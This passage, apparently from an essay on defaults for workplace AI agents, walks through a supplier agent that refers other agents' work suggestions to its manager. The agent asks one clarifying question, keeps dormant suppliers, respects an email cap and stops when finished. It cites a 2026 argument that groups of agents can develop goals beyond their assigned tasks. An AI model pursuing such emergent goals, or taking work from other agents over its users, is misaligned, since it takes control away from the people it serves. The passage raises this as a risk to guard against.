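The idle default also needs a rule about who may put an idle agent back to work. If another agent in the office suggests more work to the supplier agent, the supplier agent should pass the suggestion to the manager. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) argues for training agents to leave authority over such arrangements with their users, because groups of agents can develop goals beyond the tasks people gave them.

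With these defaults in place, the agent responds to the manager's nine o'clock message by saving a backup and merging the twenty duplicates. It leaves the sixty dormant companies where they are, drafts the email and sends the manager one message asking who "everyone" is and whether to archive the companies that have had no order for three years. The manager replies at 9:20 that the list is for the purchasing team and that the dormant suppliers should stay, because two of them are bidding for next year's contract. The email goes to eight colleagues, which is under the cap. By 9:25 the agent has reported that it is finished, and the harness cancels the calls for the rest of the day.

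The manager then adds a line to the agent's standing instructions, with a name and a date, saying that "everyone" means the purchasing team in messages about the supplier list, so the agent won't need to ask next month.
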